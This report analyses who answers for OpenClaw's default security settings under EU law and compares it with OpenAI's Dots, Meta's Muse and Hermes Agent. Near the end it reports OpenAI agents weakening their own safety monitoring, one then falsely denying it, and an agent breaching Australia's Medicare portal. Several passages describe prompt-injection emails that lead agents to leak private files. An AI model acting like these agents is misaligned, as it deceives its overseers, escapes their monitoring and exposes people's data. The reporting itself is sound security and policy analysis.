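The European Commission published guidance on these roles on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, but national regulators will probably follow it. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), whoever publishes open-source software and has primary control over its development and releases is responsible for it. Publishers who charge for the software count as manufacturers, and those who use free software to make money from something else can count as manufacturers too. Offering optional paid support doesn't make a publisher a manufacturer, and neither does a donation link, unless people in effect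 have to donate to get the software.

| Party | Probable role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw Foundation | Steward | It supports OpenClaw and doesn't sell it |
| A company that sells a box with OpenClaw installed | Manufacturer | It sells a product under its own name |
| NVIDIA, for NemoClaw | Unclear | NemoClaw is free, but NVIDIA may use it to make money from other products |
| A company that runs OpenClaw for customers on its own servers | Usually outside the Act | Customers use a service and install nothing |
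| A contributor with no control over releases | No duties | The software is someone else's responsibility |
| An individual who publishes a free plugin and earns nothing from it | No duties | There is no commercial activity |

NVIDIA labeled NemoClaw alpha-stage software at launch. The Act lets companies release unfinished software that doesn't comply, but only for a limited test period and with a clear notice, so NVIDIA couldn't keep relying on that label for years. The Foundation doesn't become a seller of other people's add-ons just by hosting them on ClawHub.

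### The OpenClaw Foundation's position

The OpenClaw Foundation is very probably a steward. It is a legal entity, and the definition doesn't require it to be based in the EU. It provides sustained support by employing maintainers and signing releases. The Act also treats software as intended for commercial use if the manufacturers that build it into their products regularly contribute code or money, as several of OpenClaw's integrators do. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations for Open Source Software* reads the definition as covering the Linux and Apache foundations, two of the three that the OpenClaw Foundation names as its models. MCP's official code libraries probably have a steward too, since the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) presents itself and the Linux Foundation as stewards for their projects.

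OpenAI's role is less certain, because it employs the person who makes the final decisions on OpenClaw's defaults. If a regulator found that OpenAI controlled the releases and used OpenClaw to sell access to its models, the regulator could ask whether OpenAI was the real manufacturer. That would be hard to establish from public information. To be the manufacturer, OpenAI would also have to be marketing OpenClaw under its own name or trademark.

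OpenAI could more plausibly be a second steward, as the definition doesn't limit a product to one. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, complains in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) that the Commission did not exempt organisations that give only incidental support. OpenAI would struggle to qualify for such an exemption, given how much it contributes.

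From December 2027, a steward must have a documented security policy that encourages secure development and effective handling of flaws. It must give that policy to a market surveillance authority (a national regulator that checks products on sale) on request, and cooperate with the authority to reduce risks. It must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it takes part in development, and severe incidents that affect its development systems. An authority can order a steward to correct a failure in these duties, but the European Commission confirms that the authority can't fine the steward.

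None of these duties requires a secure default. The Foundation could leave OpenClaw's sandbox off, explain why in a policy, and still comply with the Act. It already has much of the material for a policy, including an incident plan and a private reporting channel, but it would need to remove contradictions such as the two definitions of a critical flaw.

The Eclipse Foundation points out that lawmakers assumed stewards impose security policies on their projects, but many projects write their own. OpenClaw's maintainers wrote theirs, so the foundation that acts as the project's steward may be held responsible for a policy that Steinberger effectively decides.

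It is also unclear which authority would supervise a US foundation. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes a white paper for stewards that leaves open how to choose the authority in complex cases. An American non-profit with users in every EU country looks like such a case. Without fines, the authority would depend mostly on the Foundation's cooperation and on pressure from companies that sell OpenClaw-based products in Europe.

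### What manufacturers must do about defaults

A manufacturer must supply its product "with a secure by default configuration" and let users reset it to its original state. It can agree otherwise with a business customer only for a tailor-made product, so the exception wouldn't cover a standard appliance.

The Act doesn't list the settings that count as secure. Each manufacturer must assess its product's risks, decide how the requirements apply, and document its reasons. Official technical standards could give more detail, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. But *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026) reported on 13 September that the EU had not yet published a reference to any such standard. There was therefore no official answer to whether an agent's sandbox must be on.

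According to Orrick, manufacturers must still measure risk against the level of security the law requires, and can't substitute their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. Customers' dislike of prompts would therefore be a weak justification on its own for a loose default.

The risk assessment must also cover reasonably foreseeable use. A company that sells OpenClaw to offices can't assume each Gateway has one trusted operator if it can expect whole departments to share a Gateway. It can also expect the agent to read email from strangers. A seller would probably struggle to justify an email agent that can run any command without a sandbox. It might be able to justify leaving command approvals off if a sandbox and strict network rules limited the damage.

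Several other requirements go further than OpenClaw's current practice.

| Subject | Manufacturer's duty from December 2027 | OpenClaw upstream |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | Release the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities | Known flaws in outside libraries don't delay a release |
| Updates | Where applicable, install security updates automatically by default, with an opt-out | The extended-stable channel only notifies users |
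| Support | Handle flaws for at least five years, or for the expected period of use if shorter | Each extended-stable version gets support for at least a month |
| Personal data | Process only what the product's purpose requires | Memory is on and long-term memories don't expire |
| Deletion | Let users easily and permanently remove all their data | "Forget" leaves transcripts, archives and backups |

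These duties don't bind the Foundation as a steward, so an integrator that sells OpenClaw has to meet them itself. Support is likely to be the most expensive duty. A company that sells an appliance in January 2028 may have to handle its flaws until January 2033, long after the maintainers have stopped supporting the version inside it. The company could copy each security fix into the old version or keep moving customers to newer versions. If it substantially changes its software, it is allowed to fix only the newest version, as long as existing customers can move to that version free of charge and without other costs.

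### Checking OpenClaw and reporting flaws upstream

Integrators must exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free ones. The European Union suggests checking a component's update history, searching public databases for known vulnerabilities, and running extra security tests. Riskier components need more checking, and a program that can run commands and read mail should get some of the most. The integrator must make sure that its own product, including OpenClaw, complies, but it doesn't have to make OpenClaw comply as a separate product.

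An integrator that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the maintainers and fix the vulnerability in its own product. If the integrator writes a fix for the component, it must share the code or documentation. The Cybersecurity Coalition welcomes the fact that the final guidance lets companies use established disclosure channels, so an integrator could probably use OpenClaw's private reporting system.

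The maintainers don't have to accept the fix. OpenSSF's *OSS and the CRA* (2025) argues that contributors and maintainers have "no obligation – legal or moral" to help manufacturers. This is broadly right as a legal claim about volunteers, though a steward has the limited duties above. Whether maintainers have no moral obligation is more debatable when they know that a setting endangers people who can't judge it.

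Disputes over what counts as a flaw are also likely. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, with no exception for behaviour that a project's trust model allows. A weakness that lets a hostile email make the agent send out private files could fit this definition, although an early version of OpenClaw's policy put such prompt injection out of scope. An integrator might therefore have a duty to report the weakness and, even if the maintainers close the report as invalid, still have to protect its own customers.

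### The dates that apply

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, including in products that were already on sale by then. After learning of an exploited vulnerability in its product, a manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send more detail. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Severe incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notice. The manufacturer must also tell affected users.

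Reports go through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The time limit for reporting starts when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty. But the platform doesn't record that moment, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), so a company should keep its own record of it.

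The Commission lists reporting among a steward's duties, but only the article addressed to manufacturers took effect in September. The article that extends reporting to stewards takes effect in December 2027. Read literally, the Act doesn't yet require the Foundation to report anything. The Foundation can report voluntarily without taking on new obligations.

| From | Who | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
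| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers | Compensate people for certain damage under the new product liability rules |
| 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers | Assess risks, set secure defaults, check components, supply security updates and apply the CE marking, which indicates that a product meets EU rules |
| 11 December 2027 | Stewards | Maintain a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report |

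The Act's dates had not changed by mid-September. The Digital Omnibus, a package of proposals to simplify EU digital law, did not list the Act among the laws it would amend, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, marks the Act as changed, but its consolidated text carries the original publication date of November 2024. Companies should check the database again before relying on the 2027 deadline.

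Products already on the market by that deadline are exempt from most of the duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Even then, only the modified part has to comply. This helps software companies more than sellers of appliances, because another download of an old software version doesn't count as placing a new product on the market, while the requirements apply separately to each physical unit. A unit first sold in 2028 must comply even if the same model went on sale in 2026.

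In *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, Muncaster (2026) reported OpenSSF's warning that 66% of open-source practitioners were "unready and unaware" of the Act's deadline. Most of them may have no duties under the Act, but those who work for integrators probably will.

### Compensation for damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation for people who were harmed, which fines don't provide. National laws must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software. Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by a defective product even if they weren't careless, and a lack of security updates can be enough to make them liable.

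The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a product it sells, the company, not the original developers, is liable for defects in the software. An integrator therefore can't defend itself by showing that the dangerous code came from OpenClaw.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data used only for professional purposes don't count. If an agent on a home appliance wiped a family's photo archive, the family could have a claim unless it could restore the photos for free. If the agent sent the photos to a stranger, the family probably couldn't claim under the Directive, because the EU leaves data leaks to data protection law.

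The Directive also makes some cases easier to prove. A court must presume that a product is defective if the injured person shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered. The manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption. From December 2027, an insecure default could therefore lead to both a fine and a stronger compensation claim.

### Suppliers of open components under the AI Act

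The EU's AI Act adds duties when someone uses an agent platform in a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants. The provider of that system must make a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, covering the information, technical access and help it needs from them.

Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence don't have to make this agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A recruitment company that builds on OpenClaw therefore can't require the Foundation to sign one, but it may need an agreement with its model provider. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

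If the recruitment company's product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and its official declaration demonstrates the necessary level of protection, the EU also treats the product as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The product must still meet the AI Act's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness.

### A data leak from an appliance

Suppose a German company starts selling an office assistant in January 2028, a small box with OpenClaw inside and the company's name on the front. The company keeps OpenClaw's default of running commands without a sandbox. A Dutch letting agency buys a box and connects its inbox. In March, a hostile email makes the agent send a stranger the tenants' bank details and copies of their passports.

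| Who owes it | What they owe, and to whom | By when |
|---|---|---|
| German company | A report to the national security response team and ENISA | 24 hours after becoming aware, then 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix is available |
| German company | A warning to affected customers, and a fix | After becoming aware; the fix without delay |
| German company | A report of the weakness to OpenClaw's maintainers, with any fix it has written for OpenClaw | On identifying the weakness |
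| OpenClaw Foundation | A report to the authorities, if this counts as an exploited vulnerability in OpenClaw | 24 hours after becoming aware, with the same later deadlines |
| OpenClaw Foundation | Cooperation with a market surveillance authority, including its security policy | On request |
| Letting agency | A report to the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Letting agency | A warning to the tenants, because leaked passports and bank details create a high risk | Without undue delay |

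The German company has the most to lose. It could have turned on a sandbox before selling the box, and its customer probably bought an appliance to avoid making such decisions. If the authority decides that the default was insecure, it can fine the company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies are exempt only from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

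The tenants can seek compensation from the agency under data protection law if the agency broke that law, for example by giving the AI agent access to every tenant's documents. They probably can't use the Product Liability Directive unless someone suffers a medically recognised psychological injury or another kind of damage it covers. The agency's best claim against the German company is likely to be under their sales contract, because the Directive doesn't compensate businesses.

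If the same thing happened this month, December 2026, the German company would already have to report the attack and warn its customers, and the agency would have the same duties to the tenants. But the Act would not yet require a secure default or a report to OpenClaw's maintainers, and the Foundation's duties as a steward would not have begun.

### The limits of the MIT licence

OpenClaw's MIT licence provides the software "as is", without any warranty, and excludes the authors' and copyright holders' liability for claims and damages arising from it. If the German company sued the Foundation, this disclaimer would probably hold in most circumstances, because the company paid nothing, received no promise of security, and could inspect the code. The company would therefore have great difficulty recovering its losses from the maintainers.

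The disclaimer has less effect on everyone else. The tenants never accepted the licence, so it can't normally take away their rights. The German company can't use it to cancel promises in its own sales contract, and no company can use a licence to opt out of the Cyber Resilience Act, data protection law or the Product Liability Directive. Many countries also refuse to enforce a disclaimer for deliberate harm, and some extend this to gross negligence. A disclaimer is therefore much less likely to protect a maintainer who knowingly shipped a back door than one who left a documented setting turned off.

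### Singapore, China and the United States

Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw leaves users to secure it themselves. In its May 2026 case study, IMDA calls OpenClaw's configuration "permissive by default" and advises people to tighten it. It tells organisations to keep the open-source version out of mission-critical systems, and to put controls such as the off switch and network rules where the agent can't change them. It also warns that OpenClaw by default writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears on restart, which could destroy evidence of an attack.

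Users "can consider adopting" these practices, so nobody breaks the law by ignoring them. Because the advice is voluntary, Singapore could publish it in detail within six months of OpenClaw's release, while the EU's rule on defaults starts more than three years after lawmakers adopted it. But the advice protects only organisations that read it. Microsoft and Tencent, which contributed their experience to the case study, also employ some of OpenClaw's maintainers. Those employees could propose building some of the advice into the defaults, which would help people who never read government guidance.

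IMDA's references include guidance on OpenClaw that the Chinese government publicised in March 2026. The guidance's title names cloud providers and developers as well as users. Cloud providers are a sensible audience because a company that offers OpenClaw pre-installed chooses the default settings for every customer who uses it.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started with research and voluntary standards. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents. NIST can't fine a company for shipping an insecure default, but large customers often write its standards into contracts, and a court may consider them when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. A shared test for agent sandboxes would also help European manufacturers, who have to justify their defaults without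 an official standard.

### Who should answer for upstream defaults

The case for making liability follow commercial use is strong. The seller earns money from the product, knows roughly who will use it, and can change the settings before anyone installs it. A volunteer who publishes code has much less control over how strangers use it. If publishing free software carried a manufacturer's duties, many people would stop publishing it or block European users, and companies would lose code they now get for free.

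*EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem*, written while the Act was still a draft, proposes requiring manufacturers to invest in the security of the open-source components they use. Lawmakers required only due diligence and the sharing of fixes, which a manufacturer can do without paying for any upstream work.

The main objection is that many people get OpenClaw without going through a commercial seller. Someone who installs it at home has no manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act and no claim against the maintainers under the Product Liability Directive. The GDPR doesn't require anyone to choose private defaults for that person, and the licence disclaims the authors' liability. Each result is reasonable on its own, but together they mean that nobody is legally required to turn on the sandbox for the users least able to judge the risk.

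Supporters could reply that the rules will improve the original project indirectly. From December 2027, every company that sells an OpenClaw product in the EU will need defaults it can defend. Maintaining the same changes separately would waste money, so the companies would have good reason to build them into OpenClaw together. This is plausible for protections that users hardly notice, but less likely for a sandbox that makes some tasks fail, because integrators can turn it on for their own customers and advertise it as a reason to pay.

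The EU could close part of the gap without treating the Foundation as a manufacturer. It has the power to create voluntary security attestations for open-source software, which integrators could help to fund, but by September it had not set up a scheme. An attestation could require a secure default configuration in the free version. Lawmakers could also require stewards to publish a short risk assessment for each major default, including the reason for leaving a protection off. OpenClaw's maintainers have already written down most of their reasons, so this would add little work. Regulators and integrators could then challenge specific decisions.

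## Comparing a shared platform with a single vendor's product

A company that builds and runs its own agent can't blame a foundation, an integrator or an inattentive operator when a default turns out badly, so its product can seem to solve the problem of OpenClaw's divided responsibilities. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, discussed a version of this idea early in the year in IBM's *OpenClaw, Moltbook and the future of AI agents*. It holds that an agent will be reliable and safe only if one provider tightly controls its model, memory, tools and security. She thought OpenClaw's success challenged this view, but she still saw a need for single-provider control in some fields because of security.

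### Open code and shared control

Shared control means that several companies take part in deciding what the official version of a product contains. A product can be open source without shared control, and vice versa, though people easily confuse the two.

| | One company decides | Several companies take part |
|---|---|---|
| Closed code | OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse | Symbian, phone software that several phone makers owned together until 2008 |
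| Open code | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw |

OpenClaw belongs on the right because people from several companies can merge changes and a foundation holds the copyright, although Steinberger makes the final decisions. One company can also make both open and closed products. OpenAI keeps Dots closed but publishes the harness of its coding agent, Codex, as open source.

### OpenAI's Dots

A dot is an assistant in ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations, using its own computer and browser on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI launched dots on 29 September with the post *Introducing dots*. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI opened them to the $20-a-month Plus plan on 2 December, after two months of refining them with subscribers who pay $100.

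Dots start with tighter limits on their actions than OpenClaw's agents do. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages, a dot can ask before it opens each new website. This "Always ask" setting appears to be the default, and OpenAI recommends against "Always allow". A dot should also ask before it makes a payment or a booking, and the user has to take over to change a password or transfer money. Logins are looser, because the user approves each one once and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules that users can write and a separate check before a dot acts.

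OpenAI can change much of this remotely. In November it began sending some tasks to models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, the model Dots launched with. Until 18 November, employees in Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces could use Dots only if an administrator had turned them on. OpenAI then made Dots available by default in eligible workspaces, and administrators can opt out, according to its *Getting started with your dot*.

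Privacy is weaker on personal plans. OpenAI trains its models on consumers' chats unless they turn off "Improve the model for everyone", and Xcelcor notes that the setting also covers a dot's actions and data from connected apps. Turning it off doesn't affect data OpenAI has already used. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (The AI Downside, 2026) cites some users who said the setting was back on after an app update or a change of plan, though OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. Users also can't view or delete a dot's individual memories, whereas OpenClaw's memories are text files that the operator can open.

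OpenAI's December 2024 general terms for US users offered its services "as is" and sent most disputes to arbitration. They limited the company's liability to $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was more. A Plus subscriber could therefore recover at most $240, however much money a dot had wasted. OpenAI may have changed the terms since, so anyone who plans to let a dot make purchases should read the current version. Users with complaints would normally start with OpenAI's support staff. People in the EU can also complain to their national data protection authority, and the Irish authority would usually lead the case because OpenAI's European company is based in Dublin.

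### Meta's Muse

Meta launched Muse, a free personal agent, on 8 September. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that each user gets a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer on Meta's servers. The harness runs in an isolated part of that machine and has no access to real passwords. All contact with the outside world goes through a program called Sentinel, which the agent can't override. Like OpenClaw's maintainers, Meta's engineers assume that an attacker may manipulate the agent, but they turn the containment on for everyone.

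The user's virtual machine holds the main record of their data, and Muse sends "limited data" out of it to run the model and measure usage. Meta probably has wider access than this suggests. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the company plans a "Confidential VM" later this year to restrict its own access to user data. Meta also enrols users in model training by default, according to a summary of a WIRED review in ClawBeat's *Meta's Muse Is Better at Surveilling Than Helping Me* (2026). Users can edit Muse's memory but can't turn it off completely.

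Meta pays researchers up to $300,000 for reporting a flaw in Muse, and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. OpenClaw's early policy excluded prompt injection, which Meta can address more easily because it both trains the model and writes the harness. The bounty doesn't help an ordinary user who loses money through an agent's mistake. That user would have to try Meta's support staff, a consumer regulator or a court. What they can recover will depend largely on Muse's terms, so the terms are worth reading before connecting a bank account.

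Muse may owe some of its ideas to OpenClaw. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Mark Zuckerberg had personally approached Steinberger, who chose OpenAI instead. In November, The New Stack ran an interview with Vincent Koc, now the Foundation's chief architect, under a headline about OpenClaw "being Meta's muse" (listed in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one*, 2026). Neither is evidence of shared code, and Meta's engineers call their harness Hatch. OpenClaw's licence lets Meta reuse the code if it keeps the copyright notice in any copies it distributes. Finding that notice in Muse's Mac app would show that Muse uses OpenClaw code, but its absence would prove little because Meta keeps most of Muse on its own servers.

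### Hermes Agent

Hermes Agent is open source, but Nous Research decides what goes into it. The most detailed public comparison of Hermes with OpenClaw comes from OpenClaw, a rival. According to that comparison, Nous Research raised $75 million in July at a $1.5 billion valuation and plans to earn its money from subscriptions of $20 to $200 a month. The subscription, Nous Portal, appears on the first screen of Hermes's introductory page.

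OpenClaw's maintainers write that a self-hosted copy of Hermes sends no telemetry. They also write that Nous Portal's privacy policy lets Nous Research collect prompts, uploads and outputs, and make datasets and models from them, unless the subscriber turns on Privacy Mode. The telemetry claim is easier to believe because it favours a competitor. The Portal claim helps OpenClaw, so an adopter should check it against Nous Research's current policy before relying on it. It applies only to Portal users, since an operator who sends prompts to another provider comes under that provider's terms.

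The maintainers argue that Nous Research's investors will expect a return, while OpenClaw only has to stay useful enough for people to keep donating. The difference is real but smaller than they suggest, because some of OpenClaw's donors, including OpenAI, are businesses with products to sell.

Hermes's developers treat the operating system as the only security boundary against a hostile model. An operator who wants firm limits would therefore have to set them outside Hermes, for example by running it in NemoClaw's sandbox. Someone installing Hermes should check whether the current version asks before running a command. Nous Research can change that default in a new release, but operators decide whether to install it. Users can raise problems publicly with the developers, and Portal subscribers can also complain as paying customers.

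### Five tests

| Test | Dots and Muse | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast can someone change a default for everyone? | Within days, for anything on the company's servers | Nous Research decides, then operators have to update | Maintainers decide, then operators have to update |
| Can outsiders inspect it? | They can see the settings and test the product from outside | They can read the agent's code, but not what runs on Nous Portal | They can read the code, but not what runs at the model provider |
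| Can a user refuse a change? | Only where the company offers a choice | Yes, by keeping the old version or editing the code | Yes, in the same ways |
| Is one party accountable? | Yes | Nous Research for the software, the operator for how it runs | Maintainers, the Foundation, integrators and the operator share responsibility |
| Does it survive if a company's interests shift? | Only if the company keeps it going | Others can continue the code, but would need new developers | Others can continue the code, and several employers already pay people who know it |

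A single vendor's clearest advantage is speed. On 21 September, security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app that let malware already running on the Mac change an undocumented setting and capture the token that controls the agent. Wardle used a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone. Columbus reports that Meta removed the setting within a day. OpenClaw's maintainers also fixed January's token-stealing flaw quickly, but their fix protected only the operators who installed it.

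A single vendor can loosen a default as quickly as it can tighten one. When OpenAI made Dots available by default in large workspaces, administrators who missed the deadline got a new agent on their systems that they hadn't chosen. OpenAI did offer a preview period and a way to opt out, though vendors don't have to offer either.

Wardle could find the Mac flaw because the app ran on his own computer, where he could study it. He would have had more trouble finding a similar setting on Meta's servers. Open code removes that obstacle, but it helps only if somebody inspects it. OpenClaw's draft threat model still has a misleading label about its sandbox, despite the project's many readers.

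Users could not refuse when OpenAI changed the models behind Dots in November. OpenAI had a good reason for the change, since cheaper models let it offer Dots to more people, but a model's resistance to hostile text affects security. An OpenClaw operator can pick the strongest model for an agent that reads strangers' mail, while OpenAI chooses the model for each of a dot's tasks. The newer models may resist attacks better than the old one, but users have to trust OpenAI about that. Operators on the open platforms can avoid a new default by staying on an old version, but they then also miss later security fixes.

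Having a single accountable vendor helps customers most when it has made specific commitments they can enforce. A large company can negotiate contractual deadlines for fixing flaws and reporting incidents. A consumer gets the standard terms and, apart from rights under consumer and data protection law, may be little better off than someone relying on an open-source licence that excludes liability.

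OpenAI's finances make the survival of Dots a practical concern. Forlini cites reports that the company expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year and is struggling to reach a $20 billion funding target. Its head of consumer business called Dots "compute-heavy" in early November. OpenAI could raise the price, cut features or close the product, and users would have no code to run themselves. If Nous Research dropped Hermes, a company could keep running its copy, but security fixes would stop until someone else took over the work. OpenClaw has the best chance of surviving the loss of a single backer, though losing OpenAI would still hurt it.

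### The 2026 record on safer defaults

The vendors' default settings support the claim that a single company's product has safer defaults, at least for what an agent may do. Dots ask before many actions that OpenClaw's agents take without asking, and Muse runs every agent in isolation. But these are the companies' own descriptions, and no one seems to have independently tested all four products on their default settings.

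On privacy, however, the shared platform has the better defaults. OpenClaw sends the Foundation a version check and leaves feature statistics off, while consumer Dots and Muse supply data for training by default. OpenAI's defaults also differ by product. The AI Downside notes that the company doesn't train on business or API data by default (an API lets other software use a model directly). Someone who runs OpenClaw on an OpenAI API key therefore gets a more private default for training than a Plus subscriber with a dot, although both send their prompts to OpenAI.

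OpenAI's record of misbehaving agents has led some people to doubt that a single vendor is safer. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Dots did not exist until the end of September, so most of these cases can't be failures of its settings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates three stages: research, where the company contains models in sandboxes; internal deployment, where it monitors their behaviour; and public release. Permissions such as "Always ask" apply only to public release.

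The most serious case for the public involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI appears to have been running the agent itself, so the case is evidence of how well the company contains its own agents. User settings could not have protected the people whose data was in the portal, because they weren't using the agent.

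The delay matters more for comparing vendors with shared platforms. Australia's government could identify one responsible company but still didn't get a prompt warning. A vendor that runs everything on its own servers may be the only party that knows about an incident, and can leave others unaware for months. OpenClaw's maintainers also keep reports private until they have a fix, but anyone who runs a copy has its logs and may notice an attack independently.

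In October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). These cases also seem to concern internal use, since the monitoring was OpenAI's. They still matter for choosing a default, because a user's agent could misread an instruction in the same way. A limit outside the agent's control, such as Muse's Sentinel or a properly configured OpenClaw sandbox, would protect the user better than a rule the agent is supposed to follow.

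The Muse flaw, by contrast, was in a product people were using and came from a setting Meta had left in the released app. It affected only Macs that already had malware and did not defeat the protections on Meta's servers, so it is modest evidence against Meta's defaults.

A vendor can also withhold a model from all its users. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns less than a day before launching Dots, which ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra. OpenClaw's maintainers can warn operators about a model, but the operators and the model's provider decide whether it stays in use.

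This evidence doesn't establish a rate of harm per user. Dots have been available for less than ten weeks, and OpenAI has more reason to look for misbehaviour in its own agents than a home operator has to report a mistake. Counting published incidents would make the company look worse for disclosing them, much as counting advisories does for OpenClaw.

### A 200-person firm's choice

Suppose a firm of 200 architects and support staff wants an agent to read project email, draft replies and update schedules. It has two IT employees and about 25 project teams. Members of a team trust one another, but some teams work for competing clients and must not see one another's files. The firm is considering a hosted agent on a business plan, upstream OpenClaw, and an integrator's version of it.

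| The firm's task | Hosted agent | Upstream OpenClaw | Integrator's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits | Decide which staff, apps and actions to allow | Turn on the sandbox, approvals and network rules, then test them | Find out what the integrator turned on, then test it |
| Keep teams apart | Check which accounts and files each agent can use | Run a separate Gateway for each team | Ask whether the product separates teams, and run several copies if it doesn't |
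| Keep up with updates | Watch for new features and changed settings | Install fixes on every Gateway | Install the integrator's updates and track how far they lag behind OpenClaw's |
| Vet add-ons | Approve the apps that staff may connect | Keep a list of approved skills and plugins | Keep the list, unless the integrator does |
| Arrange the model | Check the vendor's business terms | Choose a provider and sign a contract | Find out who holds the contract with the provider |
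| Investigate problems | Make sure it can see and export activity records | Store and review the logs | Agree who stores and reviews them |
| Prepare to leave | Keep copies of important work elsewhere | Keep tested backups | Check that its data will open in upstream OpenClaw |

Under every option, the firm remains responsible for its clients' and employees' personal data, and must decide who will respond if an agent leaks something. It should also look for agents that staff have installed themselves. Columbus points out that an employee can connect Muse to a business service with an API key, a password for software. Tools that watch only for the usual record of a connected app won't detect this. A written ban would therefore not be enough, and staff are less likely to install their own agents if the firm gives them one that works.

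Muse isn't a good candidate yet. In Meta's launch documentation, Columbus found no administrator console, no way to export audit records to a company's security system, and no link to tools that prevent data leaks. Meta may have added some of these since September, so the firm could ask.

OpenAI's business products offer more control. Besides Dots, the firm could use workspace agents, which companies build for shared jobs. By default, these agents ask a person before sending, editing or deleting anything in a connected app, but OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that an agent's author can change this. The firm should decide who may do so, because one employee could set an agent to "Never ask" for everyone who uses it. OpenAI has also withheld the "Always allow" option, which gives lasting permission for app actions, from members of managed workspaces, so a company account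 can be stricter than a personal one.

Upstream OpenClaw would take the most work. Twenty-five teams need 25 Gateways, and if each takes half an hour a month to update and check, the two IT employees would spend a total of 12.5 hours a month on routine updates. The half-hour is a guess. Automation could reduce the total, but urgent fixes would add to it. In return, the firm could choose its own model, read the code and keep its records on its own machines.

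An integrator's version would save some of that work if the integrator sets safe defaults and passes on fixes quickly. NemoClaw would not keep teams separate, because NVIDIA also assumes one trusted operator per computer. OpenClaw Enterprise is meant to provide that separation, but version 1.0 isn't out yet. A small firm shouldn't be among the first to test whether it keeps competing clients' files apart.

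With two IT employees, the firm should probably choose the hosted business agent. It could begin with a few teams and let the agent draft email but not send it. It should give each agent access to one project's files, leave approval on for every change, and recheck the settings whenever the vendor announces a new feature.

The answer would change if a contract forbade sending a client's drawings to an outside AI company, or if a client demanded to inspect the system. The firm would then need a model on its own machines and either more technical staff or an integrator to run it. Before hiring an integrator, the firm should ask it to state in the contract which defaults it will maintain and how many days it will take to pass on a fix for a serious OpenClaw flaw. If the integrator won't commit to either, the firm will still have most of the work of running upstream OpenClaw, and will have to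 wait for the integrator as well as OpenClaw to release fixes.
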